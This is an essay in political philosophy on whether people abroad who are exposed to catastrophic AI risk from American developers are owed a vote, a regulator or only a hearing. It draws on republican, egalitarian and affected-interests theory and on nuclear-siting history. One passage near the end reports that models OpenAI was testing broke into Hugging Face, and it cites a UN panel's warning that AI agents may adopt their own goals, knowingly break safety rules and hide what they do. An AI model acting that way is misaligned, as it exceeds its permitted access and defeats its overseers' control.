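Gray draws on a republican idea of freedom, which is unrelated to the American party. Its leading modern defender, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2016), holds in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* that you are free in a choice only to the extent that nobody has the power to interfere in it without your permission or control. You must be able to count on being left alone even if your wishes or theirs change. The idea goes back to Rome. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that Romans thought a slave wholly unfree even if his master let him do as he pleased.

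As a rough test, Pettit asks whether people can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Good laws don't guarantee this. A benevolent despot could protect his subjects from one another well, but they would still be at his mercy because nothing would force him to continue. The schoolteacher seems to be in a similar position, since the American cap keeps her safe but she has no way to make sure it stays in place.

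Risk doesn't obviously fit this account, because Pettit has intentional interference in mind and an AI company doesn't intend a catastrophe. But he also counts replacing one of your options with a worse one as interference, and people can do that knowingly without wishing you any harm. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) describes residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 slashed the tyres of Google's self-driving cars, threw rocks at them and waved guns. They feared that the trials were making their streets unsafe, and one of the cars had nearly hit a protester's ten-year-old son. Google didn't mean to hurt the boy, but it had deliberately tested its cars on his street, so he no longer had the option of walking there without being exposed to the trial. Many of the protesters could presumably vote in Arizona, so a vote doesn't always remove this grievance.

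The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers also disagree about whether someone dominates people just by having power over them or only by using it. If domination requires using power, nobody dominates the schoolteacher while the cap holds. But then a master who never gives orders doesn't dominate his slave either, which is hard to accept.

### Who controls the limits?

Someone who holds the protection view can agree about the slave and reply that what he lacks is the protection of the law. A tenant with a secure lease has no vote in her landlord's company, but the landlord can't walk in at night or throw her out on a whim, because a court would stop him. So she can look him in the eye without fear. If enforceable limits did the same for the schoolteacher, nobody would have arbitrary power over her. Gray accepts part of this. He thinks escaping domination doesn't always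 require a full right to vote, only enough rights and standing to be secure.

However, the lease protects the tenant because the landlord can't rewrite the law on leases. The limits on American companies are American laws. If the only limits were thresholds that the developer could change, the schoolteacher would be at the developer's mercy. A statute would transfer that power to Congress, which might loosen the cap next year because of a recession or fear of falling behind China. She could sue the regulator if it broke the existing limit, but she couldn't sue Congress for changing it.

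Whether this amounts to domination depends on what makes power arbitrary, and republican theorists disagree about that. The political theorist Frank Lovett holds, roughly, that power is arbitrary when effective rules don't constrain it. By that standard, a good statute is enough to prevent domination while it lasts. Pettit also requires that the people governed impose the terms within which officials use their discretion. By his standard, the schoolteacher lives under an alien will even if Congress never changes the cap.

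Pettit's standard seems better here, because Lovett's protects her only until the people with power change the rules. Putting the limit where Congress can't change it alone, for instance in a treaty with its own court, would add little security if the United States controlled both the appointment of judges and any amendments. If other exposed countries shared that control, their people would be more secure, but only because they would have some power over the outcome.

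So the reply works only if legal limits have support from somewhere other than the country they are supposed to restrain. This requires much less than a vote for Congress, but more than the protection view grants, because a right to contest decisions under existing rules doesn't include any power over changes to those rules.

No arrangement removes dependence completely. Enough countries acting together could abandon any treaty, just as enough citizens could overthrow any constitution. Pettit can accept this because he thinks domination comes in degrees. It is worst when someone can use their power without penalty or opposition. If the United States would lose its trade with half the world by breaking the limit, the schoolteacher is freer than if it would lose nothing, though perhaps not as free as she would like.

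Pettit himself wants each people to control its own state, and a common international order to protect those states from stronger states, corporations and international agencies. He does not propose giving foreigners votes in one another's elections. Under the international order, a state would have no right to add one-sidedly to global dangers. He mentions harmful climate change and antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and dangerous AI would seem to belong on the same list. His test is whether the representatives of different countries can talk straight to one another, without anyone sounding like a supplicant or a master. Uruguay's diplomats could hardly talk that way to American officials about AI now, because they have so little they could withhold.

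The proposal does less for someone whose own government is a dictatorship. A seat for North Korea at an international regulator would give a schoolteacher in Pyongyang no control. Pettit has held that only states that represent their people can claim freedom from outside domination. *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes this, arguing that dominating even an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, at least in their power to decide how they are constituted. If that is right, the schoolteacher also has a complaint against foreign domination, though her government is poorly suited to make it for her.

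### A decision that was partly yours

Gray thinks domination doesn't explain everything that is wrong with excluding people. He imagines a benevolent technocrat who follows every rule, serves her constituents' interests perfectly and never acts arbitrarily. Her constituents would probably let her decide if she asked, but she doesn't ask. Gray calls this wrong usurpation, a term he takes from the political theorist Patchen Markell. It means replacing someone's judgement on a matter that is theirs to decide, either alone or equally with others. His real-world examples include the International Monetary Fund managing a country's budget and a city council quietly approving a development without consulting the public.

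Stilz gives a smaller-scale example of the same thing. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom their department should hire. But if the dean overruled them to appoint the candidate she preferred, she would still feel disrespected, because the dean would have made a decision that belonged to her and her colleagues.

Defenders of the protection view can use the same example to reply. The dean wrongs the members of the department because the choice was theirs. He doesn't usurp any decision of the disappointed candidate, who cares about the result at least as much. Gray's technocrat similarly governs constituents. She speaks in their name, imposes duties on them and relies on their cooperation to carry out her decisions. A foreign company can put people at risk without doing any of this. It can be like a neighbour who rewires his house badly and may burn mine down, but who hasn't acted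 for me as he would if he signed a contract in my name, which would wrong me even if the terms were excellent.

This reply seems right about most foreign risks. Congress doesn't claim to speak for Uruguayans when it licenses a training run, and its decision imposes no duties on them. If the company wanted to build a data centre in Uruguay, the decision would be partly the schoolteacher's, but she could have her say through her own government.

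One complication is that a developer may claim to act for everybody. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes its primary fiduciary duty as a duty to humanity. A fiduciary manages another person's affairs on her behalf, as a trustee does, but the schoolteacher never appointed OpenAI to manage hers. A company that took this language seriously and made large decisions as humanity's trustee would look much like Gray's technocrat. It could avoid the comparison by dropping the claim, but the schoolteacher would be no safer and would have no more say.

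The other complication is that the limit on risk determines what her right against excessive risk covers, so setting it seems more like a decision that is partly hers than a company's choice of engineers does. Gray's account can't establish this, because Gray explains what is wrong with taking a decision away from its owners but not how to identify them. Whether someone sees usurpation when impartial judges set the limit will therefore depend on whether they already think the decision belongs to everybody.

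### Equals and strangers

The third complaint is about status. Kolodny (2023), in *The Pecking Order*, argues that we can't make sense of democracy by appealing only to freedom, as libertarians such as Nozick do, or to fair shares, as liberals such as Rawls do. We also have to recognise claims against inferiority, which are claims that nobody should stand above or below anyone else. If some people make the laws and others only live under them, the first group stands above the second, even if it rules kindly. When everyone has an equal opportunity to influence the laws, no individual stands above any other in this way.

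Suppose a town lets everyone vote except people with red hair. Even if the council gave them good schools, prompt ambulances and a generous complaints procedure, and they had no other grievance, most of us would still think that the town wronged them, and more protection would not put it right. So excluding people can wrong them even when they are perfectly safe. Kolodny's account also competes with Pettit's. Kolodny challenges the republican emphasis on freedom from domination, and Pettit takes up that challenge. If Kolodny is right, the slave of a kind master has a complaint because someone stands above him, which needn't be a complaint about freedom.

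But the redheads live in the town, where every day they meet the people who exclude them, and everyone knows who has a vote. It is less clear that one stranger can be another's social inferior when only a risk connects them. A burglar with a gun, for example, has more power over a householder than any duke does, but he isn't the householder's social superior.

Bengtson's dissertation *Who Should Decide?* (2020) examines which social relationships entitle people to a democratic say. If democracy is valuable because it is part of relating to one another as equals, the demos should include the people who already have the relevant kind of relationship. Bengtson and his co-author Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen think this relationship requires that people can hold a conversation and adjust their conduct in response to each other's. On this view, future generations should have no part in present decisions,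 even about the climate, because nobody today can talk with them.

The two schoolteachers easily pass this test, since they could exchange messages this afternoon and each could change what she does in response. But if the mere possibility of conversation were enough, nearly everyone alive would be related in the relevant way, and Kolodny's account would imply a worldwide demos. The test is more plausible as a minimum requirement. People also need a continuing relationship in which one of them could come to count for less, and a danger that only one side poses to the other doesn't obviously create one.

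Stilz leaves the question open. She says the case for global democracy on grounds of equality depends on what inequalities of status between people in different countries are like, whether others see them as making some people publicly inferior, and whether an equal vote is the best way to affirm that everyone is equal. She sets the argument aside for lack of space and warns that she has not made a complete case against global democracy.

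Her second question has a precedent in nuclear politics. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. In 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid". He was complaining about India's rank as well as its safety. If a few countries permanently decided how much danger from AI everyone else must live with, others might make a similar complaint, and it would be reasonable. But Singh wanted equal treatment for states and was not asking for Indian citizens to have a vote in American decisions.

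The argument from equality is therefore strongest once a shared institution exists. If an international regulator set the limit on AI risk and gave votes to Germany and Japan but not to Uruguay, Uruguayans could fairly say that it ranked them below Germans and Japanese, even if it protected them just as well. The argument gives weaker support to the claim that exposure to risk alone puts Uruguayans and Americans into one demos.

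### What is one vote worth?

All three arguments would be much weaker if a vote mattered only for the control it gave the voter, because one vote gives very little. Stilz illustrates this with friends who vote on one another's dinners. If five billion people voted on a training run by tossing coins, the schoolteacher would break a tie among the others in about one of every 90,000 such votes. If opinion leaned even slightly one way, her vote would almost never decide the result.

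Bengtson also argues that self-government does not explain why a particular person must have a vote. If self-government means individuals controlling their own lives, someone who joins a larger electorate gains a tiny share of control over many other lives but gives up a much larger share of control over her own, a point he takes from the philosopher Daniel Viehoff. If it means the people as a whole governing itself, the people can do that just as well with one fewer voter.

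The dinner comparison needs correcting to fit AI. A diner loses something when her friends take a vote, because she could have ordered for herself. The schoolteacher has no control over the training run to lose. She is more like a guest in a restaurant where one table orders for the whole room. She would lose nothing if every table got a vote, but she still couldn't choose her own dinner, so Stilz is right that a vote gives her no real control over her life.

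For Stilz, self-determination depends instead on a shared commitment to a political enterprise, much as her commitment to her department lets her accept choices she would have made differently. On this account, voting isn't necessary. A people might freely agree to leave daily decisions to a wise monarch, provided their basic liberties were secure and they could withdraw his authority, for example through a procedure for amending the constitution.

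The schoolteacher can have this kind of self-determination in Uruguay. She could not get it from a worldwide vote among people who share no political enterprise, and she doesn't get it from an American regulator, whose authority she never granted and can't withdraw. Stilz would force a self-governing people to submit to global institutions only to secure basic justice for others. That aim could justify an international limit on American AI, but it doesn't require a vote by everyone affected.

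This is a strong case against basing a right to vote on personal autonomy. But it applies equally to the Ohio schoolteacher, and hardly anyone thinks the United States could take away her vote without wronging her. Her vote must matter for some other reason, most obviously domination or equality.

Whether people are dominated depends on what they can do together. A manager has to think twice before mistreating a dockworker whose union can close the port, even though the dockworker couldn't close it alone. Votes can work in the same way. A government that needs millions of votes can't safely ignore the millions of people who cast them, although it could ignore any one of them. So a vote could protect the schoolteacher from domination, even though hers alone would be negligible, if people exposed as she is could together impose consequences on anyone who endangered them.

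A better objection is that she might be in a permanent minority. Only about one person in 2,300 is Uruguayan, and a worldwide majority could be as indifferent to Uruguay as Congress is. Pettit agrees that majority rule isn't enough where minorities are more or less fixed. He suggests a second test: whether the people on the losing side can regard a decision as just tough luck, as they would a natural disaster, and not as the work of a hostile or partial will. Suppose the government puts a prison near your home. You can regard that as tough luck if it chose the site by standards that you and everyone else had helped to impose, but not if it always puts prisons near people who didn't vote for it. An American decision to raise the limit on AI risk would fail this test for Uruguayans if Americans took most of the profits, and a worldwide vote could fail it too.

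The size of the electorate matters even less to equality. In 1916, when women in most American states could not vote for president, one more ballot would not have changed the result, but telling a woman so would have been a poor answer to her complaint. Stilz herself thinks that equal votes reinforce people's equal standing, and that justice often requires democracy for that reason. The remaining dispute is whether people in different countries stand in a relationship that calls for recognizing their equal standing in this way.

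### What catastrophic AI risk adds

A greater danger doesn't automatically strengthen each of these arguments. It does little for the argument about usurpation, because usurpation doesn't depend on the size of the harm. Someone who signs my name to a trivial contract usurps my judgement, while someone else might endanger my life without doing so. Usurpation seems a more serious worry if AI succeeds. If Uruguay's schools and hospitals came to depend on systems whose rules an American company wrote, the schoolteacher would be carrying out the company's decisions in her daily work, and she could reasonably ask for a say in them. Her complaint would then be about how she lives with AI rather than the chance that it will kill her.

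Equality provides a slightly stronger case for a say. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill both the American president and a Uruguayan schoolteacher, but only the president has a say in whether to risk it. If only a few countries ever had that power, and everybody knew it, the arrangement might become the sort of public hierarchy that Kolodny describes.

The risk of human extinction strengthens the argument from domination most, partly because nobody could sue or retaliate afterward. Even where the law is weak, the prospect of lawsuits or of retaliation by the country downstream restrains a company that might poison a river and the government that supervises it. Without that restraint, the schoolteacher depends even more on whoever controls the limits, and if they relax the limits once, she may not get another chance to object.

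Advanced AI may also give its owners the power to harm targets they choose. No one intended the models tested in 2026 to break into real companies, but a government could deliberately use the same abilities against Uruguay's power grid. Even if it never did so or mentioned the possibility, Uruguayan ministers would have a reason to be careful about how they voted at the United Nations, just as a slave has a reason to defer even to a kind master.

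An accident fits the comparison less well. A company that loses control of its system cannot direct it at anyone, and its executives are in as much danger as the schoolteacher. But only the executives chose to take the risk. Her complaint is that they, or the officials who supervise them, could take a worse one tomorrow without the consent of anyone who represents her. An agreement that stopped the United States from loosening its limit without the consent of other exposed countries would meet much of that complaint without giving foreigners a vote in American elections.

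## Would a vote protect exposed people better than a court, a regulator or a hearing?

If the United States needed other countries' consent to loosen its limit on AI risk, people in those countries would have some power over the danger, though only through their governments. Supporters of the inclusion view argue for such power on practical grounds, saying that people without political power don't stay protected for long, even if nobody means them harm.

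John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this argument in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Most British working men had no vote, and Mill complained that members of Parliament hardly ever saw a question as a working man would, though he didn't accuse them of wanting to hurt workers. When workers went on strike, for instance, leading politicians assumed the employers were right. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, cites Mill and argues similarly that decision-makers in organisations of every kind may not give proper weight to the interests of people who can't influence their decisions.

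An American regulator might care about Uruguayans and still never ask how a model behaves in Spanish or what it could do to a power grid that nobody in Washington has studied.

Americans can't protect themselves from extinction without protecting everyone, but Uruguayans may still need defenders. American interests don't fully include Uruguayan ones, since Americans stand to get most of the profits from a risky training run. Mill's father, James Mill, argued in 1820 that people could do without a vote if somebody else's interests included theirs, and he counted women among them because they had fathers and husbands. His son disagreed about women, whose interests were plainly not the same as their husbands'.

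### Reactors at the border

If Mill was right, we should expect governments to put dangerous things where many of the people in danger can't vote. Nuclear reactors near borders look like a good test. Meyer (2024) explains in *Nuclear Power and Geography* that a border site let planners keep the economic benefits at home and pass some of the risk to neighbouring countries. It also separated potential opponents from one another and reduced the number of affected voters.

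If everyone living near a plant could vote, many of the voters could live across the border. If people live evenly spread around a plant 10 kilometres from a straight border, about 29% of those within 30 kilometres live in the other country. If the plant is right on the border, half of them do. The French plant at Chooz is almost surrounded by Belgian territory.

But planners also had innocent reasons to build near borders. Reactors need a lot of water for cooling because they turn only about a third of their energy into electricity, and large European rivers such as the Rhine often form borders. Western European countries are also fairly small, so it is hard to build anything far from a neighbour. Showing that the missing voters made a difference would require comparing border sites with equally suitable inland sites. Meyer's history is instead about why European governments never agreed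 on common rules for siting reactors.

In 1976 the Belgian prime minister, Leo Tindemans, proposed a European nuclear regulator with power over where reactors were built. He argued that national regulators were always under pressure because their own governments were involved in choosing the sites. The European Commission proposed something much weaker. A government planning a power station likely to affect another member state would have to send information to independent experts, and the Commission would give its opinion within six months.

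Even this proposal failed, because every government had to agree to it. France was building reactors quickly, many of them near borders, and lay upstream of its neighbours on several major rivers. Only Switzerland lay upstream of France, so the French had little to gain from rules that protected people downstream. Ireland came to support the proposal when it faced British plans for a reprocessing plant on the Irish Sea. The Commission had abandoned the proposal by the end of 1981.

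So at least two governments' views of the rules matched their geographic position, much as Mill would have expected. The same evidence weakens the case for giving exposed people a regulator instead of a vote, because the country creating the danger can refuse to have a regulator.

Austria did better in its dispute with the Czech Republic over the nuclear plant at Temelín, near the Austrian border. DW's *Going nuclear* (2022) reports that the plant opened in 2000 despite ten years of Austrian opposition. Austria couldn't veto the reactor, but it could veto Czech entry into the European Union, and some Austrian politicians threatened to do so unless the Czechs made the plant safer. With the European Commission's help, the two governments agreed on safety measures. The Czech Republic joined the EU in 2004, and Temelín is still running.

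People living near Tihange 2, a Belgian reactor in which inspectors had found cracks, had less bargaining power. In 2016 communities in Belgium and three neighbouring countries petitioned the European Parliament, complaining that Belgium alone could decide whether to shut the reactor down. The EU did not think a shutdown was justified. Activists later took a case to the European Court of Justice, which agreed that Belgium had not carried out the required environmental assessments, but the case also failed to close Belgian reactors, including one at Doel, near Antwerp. Perhaps the reactors were safe enough to keep running, in which case these failures are weak evidence against petitions and courts.

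Still, the Austrians got a safer plant without a vote in Czech elections, because their government controlled something the Czechs badly wanted. Uruguay has no such leverage over the United States.

### Thirty million Peruvians

Someone who accepts Mill's argument could still doubt that a vote is the best remedy. Stilz imagines wind carrying pollution from factories in Peru to Bolivia. Many supporters of the all-affected principle would create a common institution to regulate the factories and let citizens of both countries vote on its policies. But there are about 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians. If everyone voted, the Bolivians would need the support of more than a third of the Peruvians to win. They would not get it if nearly all Peruvians saw the industry as a national champion and wanted to keep the jobs, whatever happened to their neighbours.

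Stilz thinks her international commission might protect the Bolivians better than a vote would. The commission would hear them and let them appeal, but give them no vote. Having a vote might even leave them worse off, since Peru could tell them afterwards that they had taken part and lost.

Miller makes the same point more generally. When an excluded group is included, the old majority may carry on as before, or harden its position when new voices challenge it. People who want to include the group tend to assume instead that its votes or arguments will change the result in its favour. A one-off vote is especially bad for minorities. When the same people decide many things together over the years and the majority shifts, everyone can expect to win more often than not. Bolivians who voted with Peruvians only about the factories would have no later vote in which to make up for a loss.

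Miller also suggests keeping the electorate as it is and changing what it may decide. Oxford City Council can decide how to collect the city's rubbish but not how to run its health services, and hardly anyone thinks this makes Oxford undemocratic. Similarly, a treaty could take decisions about cross-border pollution away from Peruvian voters without giving those decisions to Bolivian voters.

However, Stilz's comparison is a little unfair, because it sets selfish voters against an impartial commission. If nearly all Peruvians want to go on polluting at any cost to Bolivia, their government probably won't join such a commission, or will fill its own seats with friends of the industry. Expert panels can have close ties to industry. From 1959 the European Commission had a panel to assess radiation that might cross borders, and by 1972 about two-thirds of its members worked for nuclear facilities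 or the nuclear industry. Meyer thinks they were quite capable of mastering the technical details but less likely to question their own assumptions. One obvious safeguard is to let the exposed country choose some of the experts.

Stilz allows that some democratic procedure might do better than a simple majority. Bauböck (2018), in *Democratic inclusion*, describes one for nuclear plants near a border. Both countries hold a referendum, and a new policy passes only if it wins a majority in each. That would stop the Peruvians from outvoting the Bolivians, though Bauböck admits that it effectively gives a neighbour a veto and that it would be hard to persuade voters to accept it.

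This rule favours whoever likes things as they are. If Peru hasn't yet built the factories, the Bolivians can block them. If the factories have been running for twenty years and the referendum is on new limits to their smoke, the Peruvians can block the limits. So how well the rule protects the Bolivians depends on when the vote is held and who writes the question.

### When the outsiders are the majority

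In a world vote on AI, by contrast, foreigners would far outnumber Americans. Americans are only about 4% of the world's people, a far smaller share than Bolivians would have in a joint vote with Peru. Even if every American supported a training run, it would need the votes of almost half of everyone else to pass.

Stilz's worry about the Bolivians would then apply to the Americans. A world majority could forbid American companies to do what it allowed Chinese ones to do, and China has about four times as many people as the United States. The majority could also allow the run but demand most of the profits. Foreigners have a right not to be exposed to excessive danger by Americans, but they have no such right to an American company's earnings, and a ballot would let them vote to protect themselves or to get the money.

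The schoolteacher in Uruguay could not count on a world vote to keep her safe either. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, putting safety first mattered much less to Indians than to Americans. If voters in large, poorer countries were willing to accept more risk to get new medicines soon, she and the schoolteacher in Ohio might both vote for the same strict limit and be outvoted.

Bauböck's rule, which requires a separate majority in each country, would not solve this problem. It gives each country a veto when only two are involved, but with nearly 200, any one of them could stop every advanced AI system or stop all the others from tightening the rules.

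The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts the gases that destroy the ozone layer. If its members can't reach a consensus, they can vote to tighten the limits on gases it already covers. This takes a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest, so no single country can block tighter limits and neither group can outvote the other.

An AI treaty might likewise require approval from a majority of the countries where the leading developers work and a majority of those that are only exposed to the risk. If only the United States and China counted as developers, each could still veto stricter limits. But neither could loosen the original limit without the agreement of most exposed countries, so a strict original limit would do a lot to protect the schoolteacher.

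### What could the schoolteacher make happen?

Suppose the schoolteacher hears that an American company is about to start a training run that she thinks is too dangerous. Her options would depend on which of these arrangements existed.

| Arrangement | What she could make happen | How it might fail her |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Officials receive her objection before they decide and have to reply | They reply politely and go ahead |
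| An advocate | Somebody with time and expertise argues for her | She can't dismiss an advocate who gets her interests wrong |
| A right to contest | An American court or regulator checks whether the decision followed the rules | Congress changes the rules |
| An international court | Judges from several countries hold the United States to its promises | The United States doesn't accept the court's authority, or the ruling comes too late |
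| An oversight body with seats for exposed states | Her government helps to set the limit and choose the inspectors | Her government gives up her safety in exchange for something else |
| A vote on the single issue | She has a tiny share in choosing between the options on the ballot | The majority disagrees with her, or the ballot leaves out the option she wants |

Several of these count as political influence in Fung's broad sense. He distinguishes deliberate influence from influence people have without doing anything, and direct influence from influence that works through somebody else. A worker who bargains with her employer over wages exerts deliberate, direct influence. If she votes for a politician who raises the minimum wage, her influence is deliberate but indirect. She may also have some influence without doing anything, because her employer knows that generous welfare payments would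 let her leave. And if people where she lives despise stingy employers, local opinion may raise her pay without any effort from her.

Fung applies the same idea across borders. People can act through their government's seat in a body such as the World Trade Organization, negotiate with a foreign company themselves, or benefit from a campaigner. Fung suggests that Africans with AIDS gained a little influence over foreign aid and drug companies when the singer Bono spoke up for them, although they hadn't chosen him. Fung reasons that such campaigners would probably pursue different goals if the people they wanted to help had different needs.

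But Fung also reports some evidence that relying on an advocate is risky. Researchers at Syracuse University asked the leaders of international charities to whom they ought to be accountable, and their answers included the people their programmes were meant to help. When asked to whom they were actually accountable, the leaders mainly named their donors and boards. If an American foundation paid an advocate to speak for the schoolteacher and then lost interest in catastrophic risk, the advocate might well lose interest too.

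Mark Warren's chapter, *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, relies more on powers that people can use for themselves, such as the right to sue, protest or organise. He would not give more voting power to people with more at stake, because citizens see equal votes as a sign of their equal worth. But people tend to use these other rights when something important to them is at risk, so those with more at stake can end up with more influence even if everyone has the same rights.

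This would suit the schoolteacher, who does not want to follow everything Congress does. But Warren acknowledges that people with money and good connections get more out of such rights, and he expects the rights to work only where constitutional democracies protect them.

Warren uses the struggle for civil rights in the United States to illustrate what such powers can achieve. Elected politicians did little for a century after the constitutional amendments that followed the Civil War, and Black Americans made progress by organising and going to court. Since most Black southerners couldn't vote, this is a good test of whether courts can protect people without political power, and the results were mixed. Ten years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, only about 2% of Black children in the South went to school with white children. On the other hand, most Black southerners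 had played no part in electing the Congress that passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Enough protest can sometimes overcome the tendency Mill described.

Courts are also slow. Saúl Luciano Lliuya's case against the energy company RWE took ten years, and an AI company could finish many training runs in that time. A referendum would not be much quicker, and no one could organise one for every run. A world vote might set the limit every few years, but somebody else would have to notice that a run was about to exceed it and stop it that week. For that, the schoolteacher needs inspectors who have access to the company and the authority to shut down its computers.

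The inspectors could work for a body like the International Joint Commission, which Warren mentions. A 1909 treaty set up the commission to deal with the waters that the United States and Canada share. Each country appoints three of its six members, although the United States has about eight times as many people as Canada. A dam that would raise the water level across the border generally needs the commission's approval. If the two countries had put such questions to a joint popular vote, Americans could have outvoted Canadians every time.

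The two countries had good reason to agree to this because some of the rivers flow north and others flow south, so each can flood the other. The United States has less reason to offer Uruguay a similar bargain about AI, because Uruguayan companies are unlikely to endanger people in Ohio.

Bauböck discusses a bolder proposal by the political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, in which people living outside a country would elect delegates to its parliament. The number of delegates would depend on the country's share of world income. The United States has roughly a quarter of world income, so on a simple reading these delegates would fill about a quarter of the seats in Congress.

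Bauböck objects that these delegates would help to set the agenda of a people they don't belong to. He thinks a country could let them vote on particular laws and still govern itself, as long as its own citizens decided what to vote on. But a vote without any control over the agenda may protect exposed people less than it seems to. If Congress offered only a choice between starting a dangerous training run in March and starting it in June, the Uruguayan delegate could vote to delay the run but not to prevent it.

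### What the United Nations can do about AI

Uruguay already has a place in one international forum on AI, the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed, without a vote, to create the Dialogue and a scientific panel. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out what each may do.

The panel has 40 members, with no more than two from any country or organisation. They serve as individuals and don't represent their governments. They assess existing research and publish a report each year, along with shorter briefs when they think these are needed.

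One of the briefs concerned the break-in at Hugging Face by the models that OpenAI was testing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, gave basic cybersecurity failures as the default explanation, but warned that present training methods can also lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of human control, but it found that the end of this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable systems. It also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

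The panel did not need the UN's approval for these findings, so the schoolteacher can read about the danger in an account that neither OpenAI nor the American government controls. The UN offered her nothing quite like it before 2025.

But the panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", so it can't tell a government to stop anything. Its terms give it no right to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's records. The terms also exclude military AI, although a foreign government that wanted to disable Uruguay's power grid might well use a military system.

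More scientific evidence may not arrive in time either. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned in July that governments need evidence to regulate AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

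The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners for at most two days a year. People and organisations sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the first meeting (United Nations, 2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended that meeting, held in Geneva in July 2026. Its two co-chairs then wrote a summary. If a Uruguayan minister had called an American training run too dangerous, the Dialogue could have done no more than record the objection in that summary.

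The next meeting, in New York in May 2027, could go slightly further, because its chairs are supposed to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These would feed into a review of the UN's wider digital policy, where the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

For now, the Dialogue offers a form of consultation in which exposed countries can speak but nobody has to answer them. The United States seems determined to keep it that way. The Philippine newspaper the Inquirer quotes an American official, Lovelace, as saying that the United States "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments may influence. The fear is reasonable, and an oversight body would need voting rules that took account of it. But the country with most of the leading developers has refused in advance to share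 control, as France did over its reactors.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that governments and the public will lose influence over where AI leads if it keeps developing before countries agree on common rules (United Nations, 2026).

### Would a benevolent monarch grant it?

On protection alone, an oversight body with seats for exposed states looks better than a court, a hearing or a world vote. It could act before a disaster, and with sensible rules it could prevent a large country from simply outvoting a small one. Supporters of the protection view might call such a body a better way to achieve what they always wanted, while supporters of the inclusion view might say that accepting it concedes their point.

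Stilz's benevolent monarch can hear his subjects and allow them advocates while keeping all his power. So exposed people who get only consultation and advocates have no democratic say, however seriously officials take their views.

Letting his subjects contest his decisions would constrain him more, because he would have to obey court rulings against him, but he could still write the laws that the court applies. Similarly, Stilz's commission for the Peruvian factories gives the Bolivians no share in making policy if they can only plead their case and appeal.

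The monarch would give up some of his power if he let his subjects help write the rules. So if Uruguay's member of an oversight body can vote for a stricter limit simply because Uruguayans want one, Uruguayans have some power over the outcome, even though they can't vote for Congress. If exposed people have a right to that power, the inclusion view is right that they are owed a say in the limit on risk, even if it is wrong about American elections.

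People who believe in graded inclusion may see no sharp line here. Fung would be satisfied if each person had at least one kind of influence over every organisation that regularly or deeply affects her important interests, and he counts the moral standards that shape officials' thinking as one kind. Even the monarch might pass that test if he were conscientious enough, and defenders of the protection view would then have little left to dispute. Fung avoids this result by insisting that any real system must leave plenty of room for people to act on their own behalf.

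Warren's version is harder to reconcile with the protection view. He holds that the more a decision affects a person's essential interests, the stronger her claim to be included in it, and that her powers should be proportionate to that claim. Few interests are more essential than staying alive, so if a threat to someone's schooling or housing can entitle her to take part in a decision, it would be odd for a threat to her life to entitle her only to a hearing.

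A defender of the protection view can still support the seats for Mill's reason alone. She might think that regulators who owe nothing to exposed countries will sooner or later overlook them, and want the seats as a precaution, without accepting that anyone has a right to a say for its own sake. She would disagree with the inclusion view in practice only if experts with no ties to the exposed countries protected them just as well. She would then be willing to give up the seats, while a supporter of the inclusion view would not. For now, she has good reason to want the seats, since the nuclear industry employed most of the experts who once judged radiation risks for Europe.
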